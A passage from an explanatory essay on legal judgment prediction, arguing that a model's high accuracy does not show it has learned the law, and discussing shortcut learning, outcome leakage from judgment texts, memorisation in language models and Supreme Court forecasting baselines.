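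Bench-Capon then retrained the nets on 2,400 claims of this single-failure kind. The net with three hidden layers never settled on a solution. The other two scored 97.91 and 98.08 per cent on new single-failure claims, and their rules were much closer to the real ones. Their age thresholds for women and men were correctly five years apart, but at 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65, and their distance threshold was 40 miles instead of 50. On the original test claims, the kind a developer would normally use, they scored 99.25 and 99.00 per cent, almost exactly the same as before the retraining, so the improvement did not show in those scores. He concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale", the rationale being the set of conditions that justifies a decision.

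He also tried to extract the rules from a net by running it backwards, with the decision as input and the facts as output, and ranking the facts by how strongly the decision affected them. Marriage and absence from the country stood out clearly. But two of the noise facts ranked above the claimant's sex, and distance and in-patient status were not on the list, since either can take any value in an eligible claim. Someone who did not already know the rules could not have worked them out from this list.

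### The experiment repeated, and a real statute

These nets were tiny and the software of the time was primitive, which might explain the result. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with a modern software library, ran every version 50 times and added training sets of 50,000 claims. They also turned Bench-Capon's probing into a general method, which they compare to testing one component of a program at a time. For each condition under study, they generated a test set in which all the other conditions are met, so a net can do well only if it has learned that condition. The table gives their results for nets with one hidden layer.

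| Training claims | Accuracy on ordinary claims | On single-failure claims | On the age-and-sex set | On the distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The nets trained on 2,400 ordinary claims did worse on the age-and-sex set than a program that always answers "not eligible", which would have scored 57.5 per cent. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. Training on single-failure claims raised accuracy on the two dedicated sets by roughly 30 points, even with only 2,400 of them. A developer who chose between the two nets trained on 50,000 claims by their accuracy on ordinary claims would pick the one that scored 99.8 per cent, even though it gets age and distance wrong more than a third of the time.

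The nets were able to learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the noise facts and the other four conditions, nets trained on ordinary claims scored above 98 per cent on the dedicated sets for age and distance. In the full version, a net trained on ordinary claims gets nearly all the ineligible ones right once it has learned the four easier conditions. The few remaining errors change its connections only slightly, so further training does little to teach it the other two.

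Steging and colleagues also used a real rule, the provisions of the Dutch civil code that require a person who commits a wrongful act to repair the damage. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Nets trained on all of these cases learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly, which is unimpressive because a lookup table would have done the same. Nets trained on 500 cases, covering about 35 per cent of the possibilities, scored between 98 and 99 per cent on the general test set.

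One condition of the Dutch rule is imputability, which means that the law must hold the person responsible for the act, for example because of fault. On a test set for this condition, the nets trained on 500 cases scored between 91 and 94 per cent. But 87.5 per cent of the cases in that set give rise to a duty to repair, so a net that always found a duty would score 87.5 per cent. When the act was not imputable, the correct output was 0, but the net with three hidden layers gave 0.875 on average. Steging and colleagues conclude that the nets largely ignored imputability.

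Their figures also show why the general score did not reveal this. Of the 1,024 possible cases, 912 give rise to no duty, and imputability is the only condition that fails in just 16 of those. Steging and colleagues balanced their test sets evenly between duty and no duty, so such cases made up less than 1 per cent of a test. A net that ignored imputability but got everything else right would have scored about 99.1 per cent. A balanced training set of 500 cases would contain only about four from which a net could have learned not to ignore it.

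This rule has the ordinary structure of a legal liability rule, a list of requirements that must all be met, and was not invented to trip up a neural net. The same arithmetic applies to any rule of that form if losing parties tend to fail on several requirements at once. But the cases were artificial. Steging and colleagues generated every combination of facts with equal weight, whereas some combinations are more common than others in real courts, and the experiment doesn't show how often real litigants fail on imputability alone.

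### Shortcuts and underdetermination

Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem outside law. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. It learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. The paper also cites a medical example that is closer to the housing tribunal. A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans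 from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

A hospital's token is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts outcomes in the data but is not what the task was meant to test. Legal prediction programs can use shortcuts too, as the lawyer program does. Bench-Capon's nets are a subtler case, since the facts they relied on for their high scores were all legally relevant. A lawyer shown the facts that mattered most to one of these nets would have found contributions, capital and marriage near the top, and might well have approved. She would have had to ask which conditions were missing to find the flaw.

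Geirhos and colleagues explain that an ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut because, after a random split, any pattern that holds in the training set also holds in the test set. If stars always appear at the top right of the training images, they appear there in the test images too. Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, or a third factor, such as being bullied, might cause both, and the correlation alone is compatible with either explanation. Similarly, a record of case outcomes does not settle which of several possible rules produced it.

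Training rewards every small gain in accuracy, but it may still not find the better rule, because that rule may be no more accurate on ordinary test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give evidence for this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting point. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which probe specific behaviour that matters in use. This pattern recurred in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Because the models failed in different ways, the training data had not forced them all into the same mistake, and chance had determined which rule each one learned. D'Amour and colleagues also found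 that steering a model towards the right kind of rule need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary tests. Bench-Capon's retrained nets are an early example.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, apply this reasoning to legal judgment prediction. They separate the information in a case description that decides the judgment from everything else, such as grammar, writing style and the defendant's sex. They list 25 patterns of dependence that a model could learn. Eleven of them would reach the lowest possible error in training, but only one of those corresponds to the law. As an example of the other ten, they suppose that the men in a set of robbery cases did more serious damage than the women. A model might then link heavier sentences to being male, and it would still score well on test cases from the same courts. Their analysis assumes that all judges in a country follow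 the same rules, which amounts to the fair-record premise. Even under that assumption, a model could fit the data perfectly without learning the legal rule.

### Richer data and larger models

Those who infer from a model's accuracy that it has learned the law can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters in practice. Bench-Capon generated his claims at random, whereas real cases vary in many ways, and that variety might expose a rule with a missing condition. Today's models are also far larger than his nets and generalise much better. Both points have some merit.

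Bench-Capon himself observed that people with no chance of a benefit seldom claim it, so real claimants might fail on only one or two conditions, and narrowly. Real records would then look more like his claims that failed a single condition, from which the nets learned better rules. A high score would also be far more informative. If half the claimants are ineligible, and each of those fails exactly one of six conditions, with failures spread equally among them, a model that ignores one condition scores 91.7 per cent and a model that ignores two scores 83.3 per cent. A score of 99 per cent would then be strong evidence that a model does neither. Bench-Capon did not think the argument conclusive, since it assumes that claimants understand the conditions well enough to know when they have no chance.

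Conversely, if everyone knows that only spouses qualify, nobody else will apply, and the record will contain no claim whose outcome depends on marriage. A model could then ignore that condition without losing accuracy, however many millions of claims the agency added. More cases from the same source add variety, but mostly in features that already varied. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that systematic biases in image collections persist as the collections grow by orders of magnitude.

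*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) gives some direct evidence that more data can improve a model's rules as well as its score. The study used artificial cases generated from a structured version of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, which legal experts had helped to draw up. A case is a violation only if five issues all come out a certain way, and the issues depend on 32 yes-or-no facts. Nets trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on the ordinary test, using the Matthews coefficient scaled so that 100 is perfect. On separate tests of the five issues, they scored almost 100 on three but only 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complicated. These gaps are much smaller than in the welfare experiment. As the number of training cases grew to 40,000, the nets improved on both the ordinary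 test and the issue tests. Nets trained on tailored cases, in which each non-violation fails on a single issue, did better at every size, especially with the small training sets typical of research in AI and law. But the generator varied all 32 facts at random, which does not happen in real court records, and when Steging and colleagues introduced inconsistencies into the training cases, both the scores and the learned rules got worse.

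A result from physics casts doubt on the appeal to larger models. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model, which had 109 million parameters, predicted planetary positions in unseen systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets, to see how it would extend what it had learned to a new question. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The formula that best described the transformer's answers made no physical sense, and five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. A comparison model given the true masses, positions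 and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained to produce legal moves nearly always succeeded, but when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves. It had recovered only as much of the position as its original task required. By analogy, a model trained to output "eligible" or "not eligible" may learn only as much of the law as it needs to reproduce the recorded outcomes.

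The analogy has limits. Vafa and colleagues tested what happens when a model moves to a new task, which is harder than predicting the next benefit claim. Their transformer had also seen only coordinates, whereas a large language model has usually read statutes, judgments and commentary before anyone shows it a set of cases. A model that has read the age condition does not have to infer it from a pattern of refusals. This is the strongest argument for large models. In terms of Bayes' theorem, however, having read the statute raises the odds that the model has the right rule before anyone sees its score. If the test cases do not separate the right rule from the wrong rules that could pass for it, a score of 99 per cent does not raise those odds any further. A model that has read a rule may still fail to apply it, especially if a developer has since fine-tuned it on outcomes that reward something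 simpler.

Defenders of the inference would have to show that the test set contains cases in which the legal rule and its plausible stand-ins lead to different outcomes, and that the model gets those cases right. In the example of the six conditions, a test of 2,000 claims would include about 16 in which age is the only obstacle. The model that ignores age gets all 16 wrong, but this lowers its overall score by only about 0.8 percentage points. Reporting those 16 claims separately would make the fault obvious. Test sets often already contain the evidence needed, but averaging hides it. Where the record holds too few such cases, someone has to construct them, as Bench-Capon did, and researchers have begun to do this with real cases and current language models. The results of D'Amour and colleagues also mean that a developer who retrains a model with a new random seed has to repeat the checks,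 because the new model may have learned a different stand-in.

All of these checks depend on someone who knows the conditions from another source. Bench-Capon could see that his nets had missed age and distance only because he had written the rules. Steging and colleagues likewise include expert knowledge of the domain as a step in their method. The conditions are easy enough to identify when a statute lists six of them. But where judges have built up the law case by case, lawyers may disagree about what the conditions are, and a developer can then test only for the stand-ins that someone has thought of.

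## When the text already reveals the outcome

Bench-Capon's nets could not have copied the answer from their inputs, because each input held only facts about a claimant. Researchers who study real courts can seldom rule this out, because they usually take the input and the label from the same published judgment, and the input may contain traces of the result. This is usually called leakage, meaning information in a model's input that reveals the outcome and would not exist before the decision. If leakage explains a high score, the argument from accuracy fails at its first premise, and there is no need to ask which rule the model has learned.

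### Three tasks called prediction

Researchers have used the word "prediction" for three tasks that differ in what the model receives. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, call them outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation and outcome forecasting.

Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. In *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how often eviction cases end with the tenant having to leave, but there were too many judgments to read by hand. They gave a program the last 2,500 characters of each judgment, where the ruling usually appears, and it labelled 92 per cent of 350 test cases correctly. A plain search for words such as "eviction" did less well, partly because judges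 also use the word when they rule that eviction is not necessary. The developers accurately describe their program as identifying outcomes.

Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result after removing the ruling itself, typically using only the facts section as input. Researchers often present this task as forecasting. COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, an entry in the Brussels research project's catalogue of legal technologies, quotes a 2017 paper's claim that its input "simulates the knowledge a lawyer would have prior to entering court". The input came from judgments, and COHUBICOL objects that these are very different from the briefs, evidence and arguments a lawyer has before a hearing.

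In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a website that forecasts the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It bases each prediction on the summary that the Court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before ruling, and shows the prediction beside the eventual decision.

Only forecasting satisfies the first premise as it stands. Medvedeva and McBride report that accuracy in the dozen papers with suitable data ranged from 56 to 79 per cent. They also cite papers that used the text of judgments, with scores of 98 per cent for the Strasbourg court and 99 per cent for French courts. These figures come from different courts and mixes of cases, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the effect of leakage.

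Medvedeva and McBride found that most systems received the facts section of a judgment, sometimes with the court's reasoning. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) overstates the fault in this work when it describes most of the literature as "predicting" verdicts from texts that include the verdict, as a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, pointed out. Most of the systems were categorising judgments, and it is harder to tell whether a facts section reveals the outcome than whether a ruling does.

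### The judge writes the facts

Suppose the tenant says she moved out on 10 March and the landlord says 1 March. The deadline for her claim is 90 days after she moved out, and she filed on 6 June, which is 88 days after her date and 97 days after his. If Judge Ames believes the landlord, the "Facts" section of her judgment will state that the tenant left on 1 March and filed 97 days later. A model given that sentence is given the judge's answer to the question disputed at the hearing.

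Medvedeva and McBride explain why this is normal. Each side revises its account in reply to the other's, witnesses change their stories at the hearing, and in the lower courts the judge generally has to decide whom to believe. Judges also record only the facts that matter under the rules they have decided to apply. The tenant may have complained at length about a broken boiler, but if her claim is out of time, the boiler doesn't affect the result and Judge Ames may leave it out. A model could then learn that judgments that don't mention a boiler tend to be dismissals, although housing law doesn't treat the lack of a boiler complaint as a reason to dismiss a claim.

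Coded features can reveal the outcome in the same way. Medvedeva and McBride discuss a system for fair-trial cases that works out the result from a user's answers to a series of questions, but only a judge can answer some of those questions with authority. Another program, for construction disputes, uses the value of the claim. A column headed "value" could hold the sum the builder asked for, which is known before the judgment, or the sum the court found to be due, which is not.

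It does not follow that a model must forecast outcomes to show that it has learned the law. Law examiners state the facts and ask for the result, and this is accepted as a fair test. The date program, which applies the deadline perfectly, shows the difference between applying a rule and forecasting a result. Imagine 100 claims in which the filing deadline is the only issue. In 20 of them the result depends on a disputed moving-out date, and the judge believes the landlord in ten of those. Given the facts sections of the judgments, the program scores 100 per cent. Given only the tenants' applications, it scores 90 per cent, because it always accepts the tenant's date. It applies the same rule in both tests, but in the second it lacks the landlord's evidence and cannot tell whom the judge will believe.

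For someone deciding whether to sue, 90 per cent is the right figure. The first test would be better for finding out whether the program has learned the rule if judges wrote facts as examiners do. But an examiner includes facts that help each side and some that help neither, while a judge writes to explain a ruling already made. The 97 days therefore has to be distinguished from the missing boiler. The 97 days is a legal factor that the judge has already settled, and a model that uses it may well be applying the deadline, whereas the missing boiler is a by-product of the ruling. A score on facts sections mixes the two, and most research has had no way to separate them.

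### The "AI judge" of 2016

The best-known result in the field, the 79 per cent accuracy that Pasquale and Cashwell criticised, is a categorisation result. For *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues collected 584 judgments: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment, 80 on fair trials and 254 on private and family life. The Court had found a violation in half of each group. They removed the operative provisions, where the Court announces the result, and trained their classifiers on the rest.

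The remaining text still included the section in which the Court sets out its legal reasoning. According to Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues, some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome stayed in the input and made the reported accuracy too high. These arguments were probably not the main source of the 79 per cent. A later study that corrected the extraction reached 75 per cent on nine articles of the Convention, and Aletras and colleagues found that the facts predicted the outcome better than any other section. The doubt about their study therefore mostly concerns the facts section.

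Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications or to the parties' briefs, so they used judgments as what they called a crude proxy. They acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights might tailor its account of the facts to the outcome it preferred, but they gave three reasons to think the risk was small. The Court seldom investigates facts and mostly relies on what national courts have found. It has to write neutrally, which makes glaring omissions unlikely. And the parties usually dispute what the facts mean in law, not the facts themselves. The first reason is a good one, because it means that the judges rarely have to choose between conflicting accounts of the facts. But none of the three stops a judge from selecting, from an agreed record, the events that matter to a ruling already reached. Aletras and colleagues claimed that their method could predict outcomes from applications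 and briefs if judgments resemble those documents closely enough. They did not test that condition, and they said it needed more evidence.

The newspapers left out the condition. Bailiwick Express' *An AI judge has correctly predicted the outcome of European Court cases* (2016) said that the program could weigh legal evidence and "moral questions of right and wrong", and that it reached its own judicial decision in each case. The *Daily Telegraph* used almost the same words. Prakken (2024) shows them on a slide in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* Legal Futures' *The robot judge* compared the result with a 2004 statistical model that had predicted 75 per cent of US Supreme Court cases, although that model had forecast cases the Court had not yet decided. The British Society for Computers and Law (2016) complained within days that the mainstream media had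 "predictably oversimplified" an interesting study.

Aletras told reporters that he did not expect computers to replace judges. A less obvious misunderstanding was that the system could predict a case before the Court had written its decision. The World Economic Forum's *This 'AI judge' is predicting the results of human rights cases* (2016) quotes his co-author Vasileios Lampos, who called the work the first to predict judgments from "text prepared by the court". Someone deciding whether to apply to the Court does not have that text. Prakken writes that the system "needs most of the decision to be predicted". The paper also suggested that the Court might use such a system to deal first with the applications most likely to reveal violations, but nobody had tested the classifiers on applications.

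### The same cases before and after judgment

The Strasbourg court publishes early summaries of some applications, so researchers can check how much the choice of document affects predictions. The Court sends these summaries, with questions, to the government concerned in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of applications. In their 2021 paper on forecasting, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues gave the same kinds of model the same cases in two forms, first as these early summaries and then as the facts sections of the eventual judgments. They trained on older cases and tested on cases from one later year, repeating this for five test years. The table gives the macro-F1 for a classifier that weights short word sequences and for a hierarchical version of BERT.

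| Model and input | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, facts from the judgment | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Word sequences, early summary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hierarchical BERT, facts from the judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical BERT, early summary | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In the 2019 test, 311 of the 540 cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Hierarchical BERT was right 92 per cent of the time with the facts from the judgment and 65 per cent with the early summary, which cut its lead over this baseline from 34 percentage points to seven. It was also clearly better than the word counter at categorising in every year but 2020, but it was no better at forecasting, so comparing the two on judgment text alone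 would have given a misleading picture of progress in prediction.

Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues take the drop as a sign that hindsight shapes how the Court writes the facts. They also considered whether the judgments did better because they contained more text, since the facts sections averaged 2,000 words and the summaries 1,800. When they trimmed each facts section to the length of its summary, the word-sequence model did about as well as before (0.83 in 2019 and 0.77 in 2018). The phrases this model weighted most heavily were longer for judgments than for summaries, averaging about two and a half words against one and a half. That fits the idea that the model had picked up set wording from the Court's judgments, though the length of a phrase cannot show that it revealed the outcome.

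But texts of equal length can differ in content. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment adds what emerged from the government's reply and the Court's examination. Some of that material is hindsight, but the rest is ordinary evidence that a lawyer would have read before the hearing and could properly have used in a forecast. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues note that the early summaries are one-sided, and, as one would expect, their models were noticeably worse at recognising cases without a violation when given those summaries. The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 therefore combines the effects of removing leakage and removing information, and the experiment cannot separate them. Separating them would require both parties' full submissions from before the judgment, which courts seldom publish.

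An earlier study of complaints against American lawyers, which Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues cite, shows how much predictions can improve with information from a later stage of a case. The task was to predict whether the bar association would investigate a complaint or close it. The text of the complaint gave a weighted F1 of at most 0.52. Adding the codes that intake staff assign to each allegation raised it to 0.70. The codes are fair inputs for a forecast because they came before the outcome. But staff have already begun to assess a complaint when they pick a code, so a model that uses the codes relies on their knowledge of the rules.

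The Strasbourg summaries also reflect some of the Court's legal expertise. In a Hungarian case from 2014, the Court asked the government whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment, in breach of Article 3. This question gives a model the relevant article and the fact the Court considers important. The applicant did not have the question when deciding whether to apply, and Medvedeva and McBride conclude that the summaries can help only people whose cases are already under way.

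The year 2020 does not fit the pattern. The scores on judgment text fell sharply, to roughly the level of the forecasts, and the hierarchical network did slightly better with the early summaries. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, found no explanation, and treat the year as an anomaly. The other four years agree well enough to make the general finding safe, but 2020 shows that a score can change sharply from one year to the next for reasons that nobody has identified.

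Medvedeva and McBride cite the ADELE project as an example of what can go wrong when developers ignore these problems. The project put a predictor for Italian and Bulgarian value-added tax cases on a public website, where visitors can type in their own claims. The developers had trained and tested it on text from judgments, so nobody knows how well it works on claims that visitors write.

### Employment tribunals and 200 phrases

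Where no earlier documents are available, a researcher can try to remove the wording that reveals the outcome from the judgment itself. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried this on judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Because one judgment often settles several claims, they separated 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims. Claimants won 39.5 per cent of these and lost 48.8 per cent. The rest ended in some other way, such as an order to submit more evidence.

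For each claim, the models received only a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of the case, typically about 80 words long. Language models had written both texts from the full judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert read the full judgments and labelled the 1,128 test claims. Watson and colleagues then asked law PhD students specialising in employment law to predict the results from the same short texts.

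The best models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for the legal experts. A program that always predicted a loss would have scored about 0.22. A company selling such a system could have advertised it as better than employment lawyers.

Watson and colleagues give several reasons not to believe that. Human annotators had marked 289 of the test claims as containing language that hinted at the result, and all but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the others. The exception counted single words, so it could not pick up a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". Watson and colleagues then had a language model, DeepSeek, check the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple classifier used. DeepSeek flagged 200 as likely to disclose the result, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". They used this list in three further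 experiments. The macro-F1 scores are out of 100.

| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases masked in training and in the test | 61.62 |

Using only the flagged phrases, 4 per cent of its vocabulary, the classifier still beat the experts. Yet removing those phrases barely hurt its performance. Masking them only in the test lowered its score by 1.42 points, which would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims if the score were plain accuracy, and retraining without them recovered about half of that loss. Both findings can hold if the flagged phrases and the remaining ones carry much the same information.

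Watson and colleagues conclude that models will take shortcuts when these are available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" without them. They sensibly recommend that researchers treat judgments as possibly contaminated and audit them rather than discard them. Their claim about legal signals goes further than the experiment supports, because it depends on the quality of the list of phrases and on what the classifier used in their place.

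DeepSeek's list of revealing phrases was rough. To check it, a law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's labels. They agreed with each other on 73 per cent of the phrases. The PhD candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67 per cent and the professor on 53 per cent. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, so a reviewer who marked every phrase as a leak would also have reached 67 per cent, and one who tossed a coin would have reached 50 per cent on average. Watson and colleagues reply that the list needs only to be rich in revealing phrases, not exact. That would be enough to show that a classifier can exploit such phrases, but it is weak evidence that the text no longer reveals the outcome once they are removed.

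The list probably includes some phrases that are not leaks and misses some that are. One flagged phrase that pushes the classifier strongly towards predicting a win is "unauthorised deduction from". This is part of the ordinary name of a claim for unpaid wages, and a worker would write it on the claim form long before any hearing. A classifier that uses it has learned that wage claims often succeed. To that extent, the score of 56.07 overstates what leakage alone can achieve. The list also misses leaks because masking "claimant failed to" leaves the rest of the sentence in place, which may be "provide any evidence". Judges can signal disbelief in many ways, and a list of 200 three-word phrases will not contain them all. Some of the 61.62 may therefore be leakage that the audit missed.

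Even if no outcomes had leaked into the text, the score of 61.62 would not necessarily reflect knowledge of the law. A classifier can learn from the claim descriptions how often each type of claim succeeds, and 32,030 training claims are enough to estimate those rates with some precision. This is also the most likely reason it beat the experts. Nobody can properly apply the law of unfair dismissal to an 80-word summary, so the experts could make little use of their legal knowledge, while the classifier could still rely on the success rates. Its lead is fair evidence that it has learned the patterns in the tribunal's decisions better than the experts have.

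### Models that may have read the judgment

A large language model's training data can also contain the outcome, either in the judgment itself or in what lawyers, journalists and professors have written about it. Removing every hint from the input does not help if the model can still match the input to the case.

Lawlor predicted *Gideon v. Wainwright* with logical formulas. Any current language model given the facts of the case would also predict that the prisoner wins, but through memorisation, since the outcome is in every American textbook on criminal procedure. Removing the names would not hide the case, because the facts would still describe a Florida prisoner who petitioned the Supreme Court after a judge refused him a lawyer. Even in an obscure right-to-counsel appeal from 1962 that the model has never come across, it may predict a win for the defendant because it knows how *Gideon*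 was later decided, which no lawyer knew at the time. Watson and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, and they observe that in law it can come from later judgments and commentary as well as from the decision itself.

Instructions to the model do not solve either problem. The prompt in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tells the model to act as a legal assistant, presents the facts of a "new case" about freedom of expression and asks it to predict the Strasbourg court's ruling. Calling the case new does not change what was in the model's training data, so the answer is a forecast only if the Court ruled after the model's training ended.

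Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan use an example from outside law to show how large the effect of memorisation can be. The original GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021. On easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A human programmer who could solve the first ten would have solved some of the others. Kapoor and his colleagues add that memorisation is a matter of degree. Even if a particular exam question was not in a model's training data, several similar ones probably were, so the model can answer it with much shallower reasoning than a student would need.

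For court decisions, the remedy is to test only on those handed down after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. The training text cannot contain those decisions, commentary on them, or later cases that cite them. The test therefore rules out both memorisation and look-ahead, without requiring researchers to search the training data, which developers rarely publish.

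The cutoff date has to be right, though, and outsiders cannot always check it. Developers often continue training a model after the main collection of text ends. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan point out that newer test questions can get into the training data by accident, such as when users type them into a chatbot whose conversations the developer later uses for training. A sudden fall in scores at the cutoff is therefore strong evidence of contamination, but steady scores across it do not show that the test was uncontaminated. A model that can search the web during the test may also look up the judgment.

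A sudden fall in a model's score can have causes other than memorisation. The Strasbourg word-sequence classifier learned only from the training cases that researchers gave it, so it had no internet text to remember, but its macro-F1 on judgment text still dropped from 0.79 in the 2019 test to 0.62 in the 2020 test. If a language model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 had shown the same drop, almost everyone would have blamed memorisation. To guard against this mistake, a researcher can run a simple classifier on the same cases and check whether its score also falls.

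Testing a model on cases decided after its training cutoff also doesn't stop the facts section from revealing the outcome. If a court rules in June and a researcher gives a model with a March cutoff the facts from the June judgment, the model cannot have memorised the result, but the judge wrote those facts with the result in mind. To test whether a language model can forecast decisions, researchers need decisions made after the cutoff and documents written before those decisions.

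Medvedeva and McBride propose a design that meets both conditions for any kind of model. Researchers would collect the documents in pending cases, obtain the predictions, and wait for the courts to rule. Nothing could leak from the judgments because they would not have been written yet. But the test would be slow and cover few cases. The Strasbourg court often takes years to decide a case after publishing its summary, by which time the model under test may be out of use. The Court's chambers decided 762 cases in 2020 under all the articles of the Convention, so a test on one article over a few months might have only a few dozen. Even with 100 cases, a model that gets 80 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. Each set of cases can also serve as this kind of test only once, because the judgments then go online, where the developer of the next model can collect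 them.

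## Supreme Court forecasts, base rates and ideology

The US Supreme Court is the easiest court to forecast in the strict sense, because nearly everything in a case is public before the ruling. Anyone can read the lower court's decision, both sides' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question the lawyers. The same nine justices sit in nearly every case, and each has a voting record. Researchers can therefore meet the first premise of the argument from accuracy, that the model's input did not reveal the outcome. They still have to test the second and third premises, that the scores beat a baseline and that legal regularity accounts for the difference.

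### Six facts against 83 experts

Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model's forecasts of Supreme Court decisions in the 2002 term, which began in October 2002, with those of a panel of lawyers. Stiglitz (2026) describes the set-up in *The Predictable Court*. The model was a set of decision trees that used only six facts about each case: the federal circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling leaned liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal made a constitutional claim. The panel had 71 law professors and 12 practising appellate lawyers. Ruger and colleagues asked each of them only about cases in their own field, before oral argument.

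The model and the experts predicted individual justices' votes about equally well, at 67 to 68 per cent. But the model picked the winner in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for individual experts. Using the majority prediction of the experts on each case raised their accuracy to 66 per cent.

Two models that predict justices' votes equally well can differ in how well they predict case outcomes, because the outcome depends on which votes a model gets wrong. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, points out that a model can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the result if it is wrong about the pivotal members of the majority. A model can predict the wrong winner in a 5–4 case by missing one vote, but it can miss three votes in a unanimous case and still predict the right winner.

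None of the six facts covers what the statute says, which precedents apply or how good the arguments are. The experts knew all of that, yet their forecasts were less accurate than those based on the six facts. The usual account omits a comparison with a forecaster who gives the same answer in every case. Without it, the result looks like strong evidence that forecasting the Court takes little knowledge of the law.

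### The commonest outcome

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases, and it takes one when at least four justices vote to hear it. Justices seldom vote to hear a case if they think the lower court ruled correctly. Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, estimates in Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that the Court reverses the lower court about 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always predicts reversal, without reading the briefs, can therefore come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of Ruger's model.

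Although the Supreme Court now reverses more often than it affirms, it affirmed in 16,718 of 28,009 cases between 1816 and 2015, so always predicting "affirm" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. The random forest that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman describe in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* did ten points better, correctly predicting 70.2 per cent of cases and 71.9 per cent of votes. Over the last hundred years, however, it beat a baseline tuned with hindsight by only about five points. Congress gave the Court wide control over its docket in 1925, which helps to explain why always predicting the same outcome later became harder to beat.

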